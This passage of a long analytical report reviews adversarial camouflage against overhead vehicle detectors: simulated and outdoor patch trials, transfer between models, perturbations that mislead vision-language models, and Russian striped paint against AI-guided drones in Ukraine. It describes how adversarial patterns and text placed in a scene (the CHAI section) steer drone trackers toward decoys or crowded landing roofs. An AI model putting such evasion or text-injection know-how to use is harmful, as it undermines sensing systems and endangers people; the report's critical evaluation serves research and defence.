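| No patch | 56% (unaltered) | 56% (unaltered) | none |
| Roof | 20% | 6% | 73% |
| Ground, three sides | 27% | 7% | 86% |
| Ground, two sides | 40% | 11% | 67% |

Woo and Lee call the three-sided ground pattern the most effective in the digital test. It was by object score, but the roof patch did slightly better on mAP and was generally the stronger of the two outdoors. They also attribute the damage mainly to the computed patterns rather than to simple covering. Their control test suggests otherwise for the roof patch, where random colours account for 36 of the 50 points of mAP lost. Computation mattered far more for the two-sided ground pattern, where random colours account for only 17 of the 45 points lost.

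Full-surface camouflage covers the whole vehicle, so some of it faces the camera from any direction. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, computed patterns for small cars, then added restrictions to make them practical. They scored each design by the share of previously detected cars that the detector now missed, minus any cars it newly found. They computed the patterns using simple computer graphics, then repeated the test with more realistic graphics that model how light behaves.

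| Pattern on the car | Simple graphics | Realistic graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 96% | 70% |
| 15 cm blocks | 95% | 64% |
| Windows left clear | 76% | 44% |
| Five fixed colours, taken from the surroundings | 37% | 56% |
| All three restrictions | 13% | 45% |
| Random colours, unrestricted | 1% | 16% |
| Random blocks in the five fixed colours | 3% | 20% |

The unrestricted pattern lost 26 points when moved from one kind of computer graphics to another, so results from one simulator may not hold in another. The practical design did better in the realistic test than in the simple one, but so did random blocks of colour. The detectors had trained on the simple graphics, so they were probably worse at recognising the realistic cars, and any unusual paint could make them miss one. Random blocks hid 20 per cent of cars in the realistic test, so optimising the practical design added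 perhaps 25 points.

These figures probably also overstate how well the patterns would work in a real attack. The researchers computed each pattern against three detectors and then tested it on the same three, all trained on synthetic images. On real photographs, those detectors reached an average precision of only about 50 to 63 per cent, while versions trained on real photographs exceeded 80 per cent. A well-trained detector that the attacker had never seen would be much harder to fool.

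The same study also tested changes to the car's shape. Attached bulges of up to 40 per cent of the car's width, with no special paint, hid 79 per cent of cars in the realistic test. This was more than any unrestricted colour pattern, including one with five colours chosen by the software, which hid 75 per cent. A car with bulges that size is hard to drive and expensive to build.

Covering the whole vehicle does not guarantee protection from every side. According to *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), ordinary optimisation concentrates the effect at the front and rear and leaves it weak on the large side panels. That would matter most against a drone approaching low from the side. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still favours whole-vehicle patterns over local patches because they work better as the viewpoint changes.

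*ALLUDE* (2026) tested several published patterns on a simulated Audi under changing weather and camera positions. The older patterns became less effective when conditions differed from a clear noon and a fixed camera, and the study warns that tests from static viewpoints can overstate how well camouflage works. Its own pattern reduced mAP to zero in all nine kinds of weather. However, the researchers computed and tested that pattern against the same type of detector, using only that model of car.

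A bright, blotchy vehicle may also attract human attention. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) addresses this by using image-editing software to borrow colours and textures from the vehicle's surroundings. The resulting patterns look less suspicious and work on some detectors that the attacker never used. However, the method edits flat pictures without modelling the vehicle's shape or changes in viewpoint, so it loses much of the benefit of full-surface camouflage. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) found that software can also detect overhead patches easily.

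### Transfer between detectors

An attacker who does not have the target model depends on transfer, meaning that a patch made for one model also works on another. How well patches transfer varies widely. *AdvSerial* (2026) computed patches to hide pedestrians from cameras mounted on street infrastructure and tested each one on several detectors. Transfer was strongest between related models. A patch made for YOLOv5 succeeded 87 per cent of the time on YOLOv2, an older member of the same family. Patches made for YOLO models succeeded only 4 to 30 per cent of the time on Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that might hold an object and then classifies each one.

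Patches made for a detector based on the transformer, a newer network design that relates every part of an image to every other, succeeded about 74 per cent of the time on YOLO models. Patches made for YOLO models succeeded 16 to 62 per cent of the time on the transformer-based detector. An attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use might therefore do better to design patches against a transformer, although one study of pedestrians is weak evidence for that.

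*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN in both directions. The studies used different methods, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Together they suggest that poor transfer in one experiment may be due as much to how the researchers computed the patch as to real differences between detectors. Both studies concern people seen by ground-level or street cameras, whereas a vehicle 30 pixels long leaves far fewer pixels for a patch.

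The usual way to improve transfer is to compute the pattern against several models at once, by adding up their scores and minimising the total. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues did this with three detectors. This pushes the software towards weaknesses that the models share, but requires another compromise. Keeping the architecture secret offers a defender some protection against patches, probably more than in the RAND experiment with altered digital pictures, but relying on it would be unwise.

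### Models that connect pictures with words

An ordinary detector can assign only the labels in its training data. An open-vocabulary detector lets the operator type a description, such as "fuel truck", and finds matching regions of the image. It relies on a model such as CLIP, trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures to turn images and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. A vision-language model answers questions about an image in sentences.

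Open-vocabulary detectors have trouble with overhead images even when nobody attacks them. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) notes that they can do badly on ambiguous categories that lack a precise description, which are common in such images. Their wider vocabulary does not make them immune to patches either. When the prompt was "a car", a decal that Shrestha and colleagues had computed for other models hid simulated vehicles from an open-vocabulary model 11 to 24 percentage points more often than an ordinary decal of the same size.

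Many vision-language models process images with CLIP or something like it, so they share a weakness. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) exploited this with satellite and aerial pictures in *GeoThreat*. They took a picture of one kind of terrain and changed its pixels until five versions of CLIP produced numbers resembling those for a picture of different terrain. No pixel's brightness changed by more than about 6 per cent of the full range. They then asked other models, whose inner workings they could not access, to describe the altered picture.

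GeoChat, a model specialised in overhead imagery, gave a description closer to the false terrain in 72 to 75 per cent of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did so in 50 to 71 per cent. An earlier method using a single version of CLIP succeeded in at most 12 per cent of cases on GPT-5-mini, so combining several versions and matching local details as well as the whole scene made the attack much more effective.

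The attack counted as a success if a language model rated the description as only slightly more than 0.5 similar, on a scale up to 1, to the description of the false terrain. The average rating for GPT-5-mini was 0.50 to 0.61, so many of the descriptions matched the false terrain only roughly. Fu and colleagues changed terrain and did not try to hide vehicles. The attack also needs access to the image file, so nobody could paint it on a truck.

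### Misleading text in the scene

Words are a much simpler way to attack models that process text in images. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts how Goh and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on objects and found that CLIP classified each object as whatever its label named. A later benchmark of 99 vision-language models found that misleading text reduced accuracy by 26 per cent on average. Larger models have the same weakness because it comes from how CLIP's image network passes written words into its summary of the picture.

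*QuISE* (2026) describes a further danger: text can act as an instruction as well as a label. A sign reading "ambulance" may change what a model calls a vehicle, but if the model's output controls a machine, a sign containing a command may also change what the model does next.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on drone systems, including CloudTrack, a two-stage tracker. An open-vocabulary detector first finds every car in view, then a vision-language model checks which one fits the operator's description. The researchers edited the images to add text to a decoy car, using software to choose the wording and colour. With GPT-4o as the second stage, the tracker picked the decoy in 92 per cent of the images used to design the text and 91 per cent of new ones. With InternVL, a smaller open model, the figures were 93 and 67 per cent, though that model picked the wrong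 car about 15 per cent of the time even without added text.

In another test, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing. When there was a sign on a crowded roof, the drone chose that roof in 71 per cent of new images with GPT-4o and 52 per cent with InternVL. Without the sign, the figure for InternVL was 22 per cent.

The attacker did not need the models' weights, but did need to query the same model and know the drone's task and standing instructions. These conditions are realistic for a commercial drone running a public model, but much less so for a military one. On the tracking task, well-chosen words in plain lettering still worked 87 per cent of the time with GPT-4o, while the wrong words never worked, even in carefully chosen colours. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently.

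The text did not hide any vehicle. CloudTrack's first stage still drew boxes around both cars, and a person looking at the screen could see them and read the sign. In one example that Burbano and colleagues show, the real police car had no visible markings, so the model had failed to confirm it even before the attack, and the decoy did not have to compete with a confirmed match. A conventional detector has no language component, so it would not follow a written command.

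Image resolution also limits the use of text. If a letter must be about seven pixels tall to be legible, then letters meant for a drone image at 3 centimetres per pixel must be 21 centimetres tall, which fit easily on a car. Letters meant for a satellite image at 31 centimetres per pixel must be more than 2 metres tall, and the roof of a 9-metre truck has room for four or five of them.

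## Outdoor trials of printed patterns

Five papers report physical tests of printed overhead patches, but they use only three sets of pictures between them, one of which shows die-cast model cars. The results range from large drops in a detector's scores to no success.

### Paper on a car roof

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported one of the first outdoor tests in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They retrained a YOLOv3 detector on about 20,000 overhead pictures of cars, reaching an mAP of 50 per cent, and attacked it with full knowledge of the model. Their roof patch was a sheet of coated paper measuring 1.19 by 0.84 metres. Their ground pattern was three paper strips around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. They filmed a side street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

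They also had an advantage that a real attacker would seldom have, because they computed the patches on 780 pictures of the same street and 500 of the same car park, taken from those heights.

Nobody can film the same frame with and without a patch, because the car, the camera and the light all shift between takes. Du and colleagues therefore compared averages over whole videos:

ratio = average object score with the patch ÷ average object score without it

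A ratio of 1 means the patch did nothing, and a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

| Pattern and conditions | Grey car | White car | Blue car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, 40 m, parked in sun | 0.251 | 0.285 | not tested |
| Roof, 40 m, parked in shade | 0.255 | 0.197 | not tested |
| Roof, 40 m, moving | 0.343 | 0.286 | not tested |
| Ground, 40 m, parked in sun | 0.429 | 0.748 | not tested |
| Roof, 60 m, parked in sun | 0.509 | 0.746 | not tested |
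| Roof, 60 m, parked in shade | not tested | not tested | 0.208 |

The patterns cut the average score by 25 to 80 per cent. Whether that hides a car depends on its score without a patch. A car that scores 0.90 unpatched would average 0.26 at a ratio of 0.285, well below a detection threshold of 0.50. At a ratio of 0.746 it would average 0.67, and the detector would still report it in many frames.

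The roof patch was less effective from a height of 60 metres than from 40 for both cars that were parked in the sun at both sites. Height is a likely reason, but the site, the camera and the patch also differed. The blue car had one of the lowest ratios in the trial even at 60 metres, although its score was already lower than the others' before the attack.

Du and colleagues filmed cars outdoors with a computed patch and with no patch, but they left out an important comparison, a car with an ordinary sheet of paper on its roof. In their computer tests, random colours cut the object score by 29 per cent on the street pictures and 51 per cent on the car park pictures, while the computed roof patches cut it by 71 and 88 per cent. More than half of the digital effect in the car park therefore came from covering the roof with anything, and the same may be true of the printed version.

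*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports new computer results but repeats the outdoor results of Du and colleagues. Its table of outdoor results cites them, and all eleven ratios and the numbers of video frames match theirs. The ground pattern lowered the object score most in the computer tests, but the roof patch performed best outdoors, measured by the ratio that Du and colleagues used. The finding that roof patches beat ground patterns outdoors therefore rests on two parked cars in one street.

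Woo and Lee reasonably suggest that the reversal occurs because small placement errors and changes of viewpoint weaken a ground pattern more than a roof patch. The width of the strips may also matter. At 3 centimetres per pixel, a 20-centimetre strip is under seven pixels wide, and at satellite resolution it is narrower than one pixel.

### A Jeep in the desert

Two papers almost certainly report the same RAND trial of a Jeep Wrangler, since they have five authors in common and the same vehicle, training datasets and drone photographer. Zhang and colleagues describe it for defence officials, and *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes it for engineers.

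The team drove the Jeep around a property in the Californian desert with paper patches attached, the main ones 1.2 metres square, and also laid patches along its route. A drone took 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres). The team attacked versions of Faster R-CNN it had trained on satellite, aircraft and drone pictures, plus one version with no training on overhead pictures. It computed each patch with full knowledge of one version and then ran every version on the footage, which also tested whether a patch made for one version worked against the others.

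Zhang and colleagues write that the attack reduced detection rates to nearly zero in tests on a computer, but they measured this by mean average precision (mAP), which also falls when a detector draws false boxes. Hartnett and colleagues report recall as well as mAP. The table shows their results for the larger patch, with mAP first and average recall second.

| Detector trained on | No patch | Random colours | Computed patch |
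|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | 5% / 12% | 3% / 7% | 2% / 3% |
| Aircraft pictures of cars | 45% / 62% | 27% / 38% | 0% / 1% |
| Drone pictures of a Humvee | 71% / 77% | 71% / 76% | 2% / 73% |

The computed patch hid cars from the detector trained on aircraft pictures. The detector trained on drone pictures still drew a box around the Humvee nearly as often as before. Its mAP collapsed, probably because false boxes on the patch scored higher than the true one. Recall in this test includes boxes with low confidence scores, so some of the boxes around the Humvee might have fallen below the threshold used in practice. Even so, "nearly zero" overstates how well the patch hid vehicles.

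Zhang and colleagues say the patches distracted the detectors until the drone rose above about 100 feet (30 metres), when the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Hartnett and colleagues could not find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. The two accounts are consistent because, in the examples that Zhang and colleagues show, the detector was distracted only in that it drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. An analyst would still see a vehicle there. The 100-foot limit therefore applies to a minor effect, and the patches did not hide the Jeep at any height tested.

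Hartnett and colleagues checked whether they had made a mistake. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches produced many false boxes, so the printing had not destroyed the pattern. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage worked too. But when the team photographed the patches on the Jeep with a phone, the false boxes disappeared.

The team blames a mismatch in scale. Each pixel in the satellite training images covers 30 centimetres of ground, so the patch 160 pixels wide represented a square 48 metres across, and the larger 320-pixel version represented one 96 metres across. The team printed the smaller patch 1.2 metres across, about 40 times smaller than the size it represented. In one digital example, shrinking either the patch or the image to 89.5 per cent of its size cancelled the attack, which is also why RAND recommends checking images at several scales.

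The team randomly varied the size while computing only one of the patches, and that patch did no better. However, its training covered only sizes from half to double, and the digital and printed versions differed in size by far more than that.

The Jeep trial is therefore good evidence that a patch designed at the wrong scale fails, but weaker evidence about a patch designed at the right one. Hartnett and colleagues conjecture that even a much better funded attacker would struggle to cover a wide range of conditions. Their detectors were also far from the best available. The version trained on satellite pictures had an mAP of 5 per cent, against 22 per cent for the baseline model that the dataset's publishers released, and it often mistook the Jeep for a building.

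### Comparing against an ordinary decal

Testers use a size-matched control, an ordinary decal of the same size on the same vehicles, to separate the effect of a computed pattern from the effect of covering part of the vehicle. The net effect is the computed decal's success rate minus the control's.

Shrestha and colleagues tested decals 2 metres wide in simulation, on three vehicles they had not used to design the decals. They used 2,534 views from 19 to 63 metres up, and counted only vehicles that the detector had found before the attack. The results below are for a decal designed with an idealised set of printer colours.

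| Detector | Computed decal | Ordinary decal | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (full knowledge) | 5.3% | 3.4% | 1.9 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 points |
| FCOS | 6.8% | 4.9% | 1.9 points |
| YOLOv8n | 6.3% | 3.7% | 2.6 points |

The ordinary decal accounts for a third to three quarters of each raw success rate. When the researchers restricted the design to colours measured from a real printer, the net effects shrank to between 0.4 and 1.8 points, so small that an attacker would do better to cover the target with a tarpaulin.

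In the same simulation, the 69 per cent success rate below 30 metres was against a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The four detectors showed no clear change with viewing angle, and for RetinaNet the computed decal and the ordinary one gave similar results throughout. A patch's success against segmentation models is therefore a poor predictor of its success against detectors.

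The choice of control can also change the result. Against the segmentation model, the computed decal succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time, a plain grey square of the same size 8.2 per cent, and an ordinary decal that looked like a cargo marking 0.1 per cent. Computing the pattern therefore appears to add 12.6 percentage points when the control is the ordinary decal, but only 4.5 when it is the grey square. A cautious tester would try several controls and subtract the highest of their success rates from that of the computed decal.

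### What zero successes can show

Shrestha and colleagues also printed small copies of their decal and tested them on two die-cast models rather than a full-size vehicle. They photographed the models indoors and on a driveway. A model at one-twentieth scale, seen from one-twentieth of the distance, fills as many pixels as the real vehicle would, so short distances can stand in for drone heights. They took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, and ran RetinaNet on them. In the 21 pairs whose equivalent height fell within the range of the simulation, RetinaNet found the vehicle in every photograph, with or without the decal.

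Zero successes do not prove that the true success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high value of p makes a clean run of failures very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any p for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The highest rate that survives solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

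p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no successes in 21 attempts, the data are compatible with any success rate up to 13.3 per cent. That range just includes the 12.1 per cent the simulation predicted for views from nearly overhead. At the predicted rate, one would expect two or three successes in 21 attempts and would see none about 7 per cent of the time. Three more independent failures would have been enough to rule out the prediction.

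The limit is also too tight, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and photographs from one position under different lamps are hardly separate attempts. If only the seven positions count as independent, the formula gives a limit of 0.35, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether the decal works.

The decal succeeded in one of the three pairs that the researchers left out because the photographs were taken from too close to match the simulated heights. In that pair, the vehicle's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. Leaving it out was reasonable because the researchers had defined the limit for a particular range of heights, but the result hints that the decal may work at very short range. Shrestha and colleagues warn against citing the 0.133 limit as a finding about full-size vehicles outdoors.

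They add that two independent studies, the Jeep trial and the paper by Woo and Lee, point the same way. Woo and Lee's paper does not count as one, because its outdoor figures come from Du and colleagues, who concluded that printed patches are a realistic threat.

### One failure in a hundred frames

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 99 per cent effective patch would expose a vehicle every 3.3 seconds, assuming 30 frames a second and one independent failure in every 100 frames. They write that their experiment predicts this, but none of their patches hid the Jeep, so the 99 per cent figure is hypothetical.

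The car park trial supports the view that failures occur in runs of consecutive frames. The roof patch left the white car with three quarters of its score and the blue car with a fifth. The cause of that difference, whether paint, shade or parking position, did not change from frame to frame at 25 frames a second. For the same reason, Shrestha and colleagues do not treat repeated views of one parked vehicle in their simulation as separate observations.

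Suppose that each success or failure lasts a full second, so that the patch faces one independent test a second instead of 30. The average time between exposures rises from 3.3 seconds to 100, although each exposure now lasts 30 frames. The chance of staying hidden for ten seconds changes even more:

- if every frame is independent, it is 0.99 to the power of 300, or 5 per cent;
- if each outcome lasts a second, it is 0.99 to the power of 10, or 90 per cent.

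RAND's conclusion that clever software could track the vehicle is convincing in the first case. In the second, a truck at 60 kilometres an hour would travel more than a kilometre and a half between exposures, so software could not easily link the exposures on a busy road.

A moving vehicle under continuous video is still hard to hide unless the patch is excellent. If each success or failure lasts a second, a patch that works 70 per cent of the time exposes the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average, the same interval that RAND calculated for a far better patch. The better results on the side street perhaps imply a success rate closer to 70 per cent. The vehicle is hard to hide because real patches fail often, and the independence of frames contributes little.

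### Why the trials disagree

The results disagree partly because the studies defined success differently. Du and colleagues measured how far scores fell, while the other teams checked whether the detector made the intended mistake. A patch that lowers a score from 0.95 to 0.60 would therefore succeed only by Du and colleagues' standard. This difference cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Shrestha and colleagues also recorded scores and found an average drop of only 0.024 across their 21 pairs, most of it from a single camera position.

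How the patches were prepared probably matters more. Du and colleagues designed each patch for one place, at roughly the size they would print it, and their method directly lowered the object score. The RAND team computed patches on other people's pictures at a very different scale. Their method also aimed to raise the detector's total error, which false boxes do as well as missed vehicles. Shrestha and colleagues tried to make a single decal work on many vehicles from many heights, against both a detector and a segmentation model, in colours that a particular printer could produce. They also designed it for a roof but tested it on the cargo bed of a model pickup.

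RAND's patches stopped affecting detection of the Jeep at 100 feet (about 30 metres), but the roof patches still lowered scores at 60 metres. The 100-foot limit is therefore specific to RAND's patches, camera and detectors. The trials also used different detectors, and nobody has run all of them on the same footage, so YOLOv3 may have been easier to fool.

Together, the trials make it plausible that an attacker who has the detector, knows the camera's height and can rehearse at the site could lower the detector's score for a parked car enough to matter. None of them shows a printed patch hiding a vehicle from an unfamiliar detector as the camera's height changes. Even in the favourable results, it is unclear how much of the effect came from the pattern, because no team filmed a full-size vehicle under an ordinary sheet of the same size. One more pass over the side street, with a plain sheet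 of paper on each roof, would have shown this.

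## Paint, tyres and decoys in the war in Ukraine

In late May 2026, Russian crews began painting military trucks in bold black and white, a much larger and less controlled trial than any described above. Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) reproduces a post of 29 May with an early picture. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* identifies two makes of heavy truck, KAMAZ and Ural, and two patterns, roughly straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls. The paint covers most outer surfaces, including the wheels and tyres.

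Photographs show that the paint exists. Its purpose is an inference, but a fairly safe one, since pro-Russian bloggers wrote that it should confuse drones that find targets with AI, and outside experts agreed. Most accounts compare it with the "dazzle" paint that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. Submarine crews had to judge a ship's speed and heading by eye to aim a torpedo, and the painted shapes made them misjudge. A drone can steer at a truck without working out its heading, so dazzle's record at sea is little help in predicting how striped paint affects drones.

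### The Hornet

The bloggers named the American-made Hornet, a foam attack drone with a two-metre wingspan that costs about $5,000 to $6,000. An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps told TWZ for *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* that the basic version reaches about 50 kilometres. Ukrainian units changed the drone's propulsion and radio links, and now reach trucks up to 250 kilometres away.

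Forces News' *Hornet drones on the hunt for targets* describes the drone's two cameras. One points down so that the drone can navigate by comparing the ground with stored maps. The other is used to find targets, and software compares the vehicles in its view with an onboard database. In one video, the label on a vehicle changes from "Manual" to "Unknown" to "Veh Arm", meaning an armoured vehicle, before the drone strikes.

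It is unclear how much the software decides, and the maker, Perennial Autonomy, declined to discuss it, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). The Azov officer said the drone can recognise and attack a target without help, but that a person in his corps makes the final decision. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation body, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike.

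The paint's value depends heavily on this division of labour. An operator who picks out trucks by eye on the video will see a striped truck at once. One who supervises several drones probably relies on the software to flag vehicles, and may never look at one it misses. If the link fails and the drone searches for targets on its own, no operator can spot what the software misses.

TWZ presumes the crews want to avoid detection during the search and are less concerned with the final approach. That makes sense, because tracking software only has to follow an object from frame to frame, and bold stripes may make that easier.

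The stripes are large enough for a drone's camera to pick up. A Russian blogger says the Hornet usually flies at about 200 metres. From that height, the example drone camera in the first section would record 6 centimetres per pixel. A 9-metre truck would cover about 150 by 42 pixels, and a 20-centimetre stripe would be about three pixels wide. The Hornet's camera may differ.

### Unfamiliar paint and computed patterns

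Someone who paints stripes on a truck is hoping that the detector's training images contained no striped trucks. The pattern is not computed against a particular detector, as an adversarial patch is. De Cubber, the Belgian specialist, told RFE/RL that a detector for this war would obviously learn cues such as forest green paint and the "Z" symbol on Russian vehicles. Stripes can cover both the green paint and the symbol. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint pushes the trucks out of distribution.

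An out-of-distribution truck may still be easy to detect. Its outline, shadow and position on a road stay the same, so unfamiliar paint may not lower the detector's confidence score below the detection threshold. If stripes lowered every score by 0.25 and the threshold were 0.50, a truck in clear view would fall from 0.90 to 0.65 and still be detected, while a distant or dusty one would fall from 0.65 to 0.40 and be missed. Such paint probably helps most with trucks that the detector would otherwise only just have found.

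The nearest measurement comes from Yeghiazaryan and colleagues' tests on simulated cars, in which random blocks of colour hid far fewer cars than an unrestricted computed pattern did. Results for trucks on a real road could be quite different, but the gap is a reason to expect improvised paint to work less well than a pattern made for the model.

Russian engineers may have had the chance to compute an adversarial pattern. Modern Ghana reports that an organisation that trains Russian drone operators obtained a downed Hornet and wrote a 100-page report on its components. Recovering the model's weights from the processor would have allowed a white-box attack, but nothing in the published account suggests that anyone did so. The fact that two such different patterns appeared within days also suggests that they were improvised rather than computed.

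Improvised paint has the advantage that it does not depend on a particular set of weights. The Azov corps also flies a drone called the Darts and other types it will not name, and stripes could work against all of them if their training images had the same gap. A software update to one drone could accidentally ruin a computed pattern. Stripes lose their effect mainly when the developers add striped vehicles, or something close to them, to the training data.

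Russia had already used the same principle at its air bases. In August 2023 old tyres appeared on the wings and bodies of parked bombers, and a satellite photographed a Tu-95MS covered in this way at Engels-2 air base on 28 August. TWZ suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare sensor images with a stored image. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

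TWZ treats this as confirmation of its theory. But Moore was speaking about models in general, during a discussion of AI and data, and the remark does not establish what the Russians intended or whether any weapon missed. It is still useful evidence from an official that a crude change, made without computation, can degrade a detector. Tyres are also more practical on a parked bomber than stripes are on a truck, because the crew can remove them quickly when the aircraft has to fly.

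### Human eyes and heat

Humphreys thinks the paint may work better than many people realise, but not for long. A person easily recognises a painted vehicle, but the model needs retraining on thousands of images of them, and crews can then change the pattern. The Economist, in an article Infobae carried in Spanish, likewise expects any one pattern to help only temporarily. It adds that people still fly most combat drones remotely, so the tactic should matter more as software takes over.

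Sceptics point out that striped trucks are far more conspicuous to people than green ones. TWZ concludes that the paint is only worthwhile where no Ukrainian is likely to be looking, even through a camera. A supply road 150 kilometres behind the front used to be such a place, but it no longer is if drones patrol it and send pictures back to an operator.

The other objection is that the paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging, as Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, told Modern Ghana in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). Defence Express, a Ukrainian outlet quoted in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, says an operator with a thermal camera might not notice the stripes.

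H I Sutton's *Russian Navy's Deceptive Camouflage In Black Sea Not Effective Against Infrared* provides some direct evidence of how paint appears in infrared. It compares ordinary and infrared footage of the patrol ship Sergei Kotov, whose crew had painted its bow and stern black. The black areas are plain in the ordinary footage but not noticeable in the infrared footage, which came from a Ukrainian drone. However, the comparison was made at night. Black paint absorbs more sunlight than white, so stripes on a truck could show faintly in infrared on a hot afternoon, though the engine's heat would still reveal the truck.

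The thermal objection is therefore strong for drones with thermal cameras, but it is unclear from published descriptions of the Hornet whether its targeting camera is thermal. Nick Reynolds of the British think tank RUSI said the paint's effectiveness depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, how the drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras, and whether the paint reduces the heat signature.

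### No public hit rate

Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the paint would not hinder strikes at all, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures and was speaking only five days after the picture of 29 May. The Azov officer also said Russia had no effective countermeasure yet, but the countermeasures he mentioned were nets and men with shotguns, not paint. At least one Russian blogger doubted that breaking up a truck's silhouette would affect modern algorithms. Brave1 said both sides were continuously adapting, but it refused to discuss details.

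There is no known published measurement of how often the paint worked. Strike videos cannot provide one because they omit trucks that the drones never noticed. A useful test would compare how often the same detector flagged painted and unpainted trucks on the same roads in the same weeks. Ukraine may have the recordings for this, but Russia could use published results to decide whether to keep painting its trucks.

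Total truck losses would not show whether the paint worked, because so much else changed at the same time. Euromaidan Press' *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1568* (2026) reports that convoys had begun travelling with four gun trucks and that truck traffic on the M-14, a supply road in the south, had fallen by 71 per cent. Suppose 100 trucks a day had used a road and drones had hit ten of them. With 71 per cent fewer trucks and the same risk to each, drones would hit about three a day, even if the paint did nothing.

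A defence source later told Rozouvan that most Hornet strikes in the three months to September used AI guidance, so the paint had evidently not forced Ukraine back to purely manual control. The paint may have been useless, it may have been on too few trucks to matter, or it may have worked until the developers retrained the model.

The idea also spread to ships. H I Sutton's *Russian Navy Reverts To Dazzle Camouflage To Hide From Drones* (2026) describes bold patterns on two warships at Kronstadt, on the Baltic, in July. Pictures from August and September show another ship there with rectangular windows painted on its side to make it look like a building. According to Focus.ua's *Скрывают от ИИ* (2026), the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi thought this might hamper AI guidance to some extent, but noted that it had not yet been tested in combat. Unlike stripes, an imitation building could mislead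 a hurried operator as well as an AI system.

### Repainting against retraining

When crews paint their trucks in a new pattern, the detector misses some of them. Someone has to notice this, then collect and label images of the painted trucks. Engineers then retrain the model, test it and send it to the drones. The process repeats when the crews change the paint again.

Zhang and colleagues used the history of electronic warfare in the Second World War to estimate how long the defender's steps take. Their figures are broad judgements, not measurements of a working AI system.

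| Step | RAND's estimate | What could slow it in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | Highly variable | A missed truck produces no box and no alert |
| Develop a fix | Days to weeks | Gathering varied images of painted trucks |
| Update the software | Hours | Reaching drones already with front-line units |
| Train personnel | Weeks | Operators may need new habits as well as new software |

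Noticing a new paint pattern quickly can matter more than retraining the detector quickly. If engineers need 3 days to notice the pattern, 10 to retrain and 1 to install the update, each pattern works for 14 days. Crews who repaint every 60 days then benefit 23 per cent of the time, and crews who repaint every 14 days always benefit. If engineers take 30 days to notice instead of 3, crews who repaint every 60 days benefit 68 per cent of the time.

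The Russians made the change to their trucks easier to notice by posting photographs of them on Telegram. Ukrainian engineers could have run their detector on the photographs the same day, although people usually photograph a truck from beside it and most drones see it from above. A subtler change that nobody publicised would take much longer to notice.

Developers can collect thousands of images fairly easily, but varied images are harder to get. Filming ten trucks for ten seconds each, at 30 frames a second, gives 3,000 images, but of only ten trucks. A model trained on them might learn to recognise only those ten paint jobs. Developers can add computer-generated trucks in many patterns. TWZ notes that digital training is fast, but that nobody knows how hard it would be to cope with an endless supply of new designs.

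My 14-day example assumes that each pattern is as unfamiliar as the last.

That becomes less true over time, because a detector that has seen stripes, swirls and blocks may learn to ignore paint and rely on shape. Each new design would then help the crews less. RFE/RL suggests that the swirls may have been a second round of designs. They were probably not a response to retraining, because TWZ had pictures of both patterns within days of the first post.

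Retraining also carries a risk for civilians. TWZ suggests training drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warns that a model trained too heavily on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a print on a building. That warning carries more weight here because military and civilian vehicles share these roads.

Russian forces may be exploiting that problem more directly. *Russian Forces Disguise Military Vehicles as Civilian Trucks Near Crimea Supply Routes* (Litnarovych, 2026) relays a report from the partisan movement Atesh that military vehicles near Henichesk and in Crimea are increasingly disguised as civilian transport. Such a disguise can fool the operator as well as the detector. Retraining the detector to flag disguised trucks is dangerous because it may also flag real civilian ones. Even without retraining, the disguise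 puts civilian drivers at risk.

### False targets

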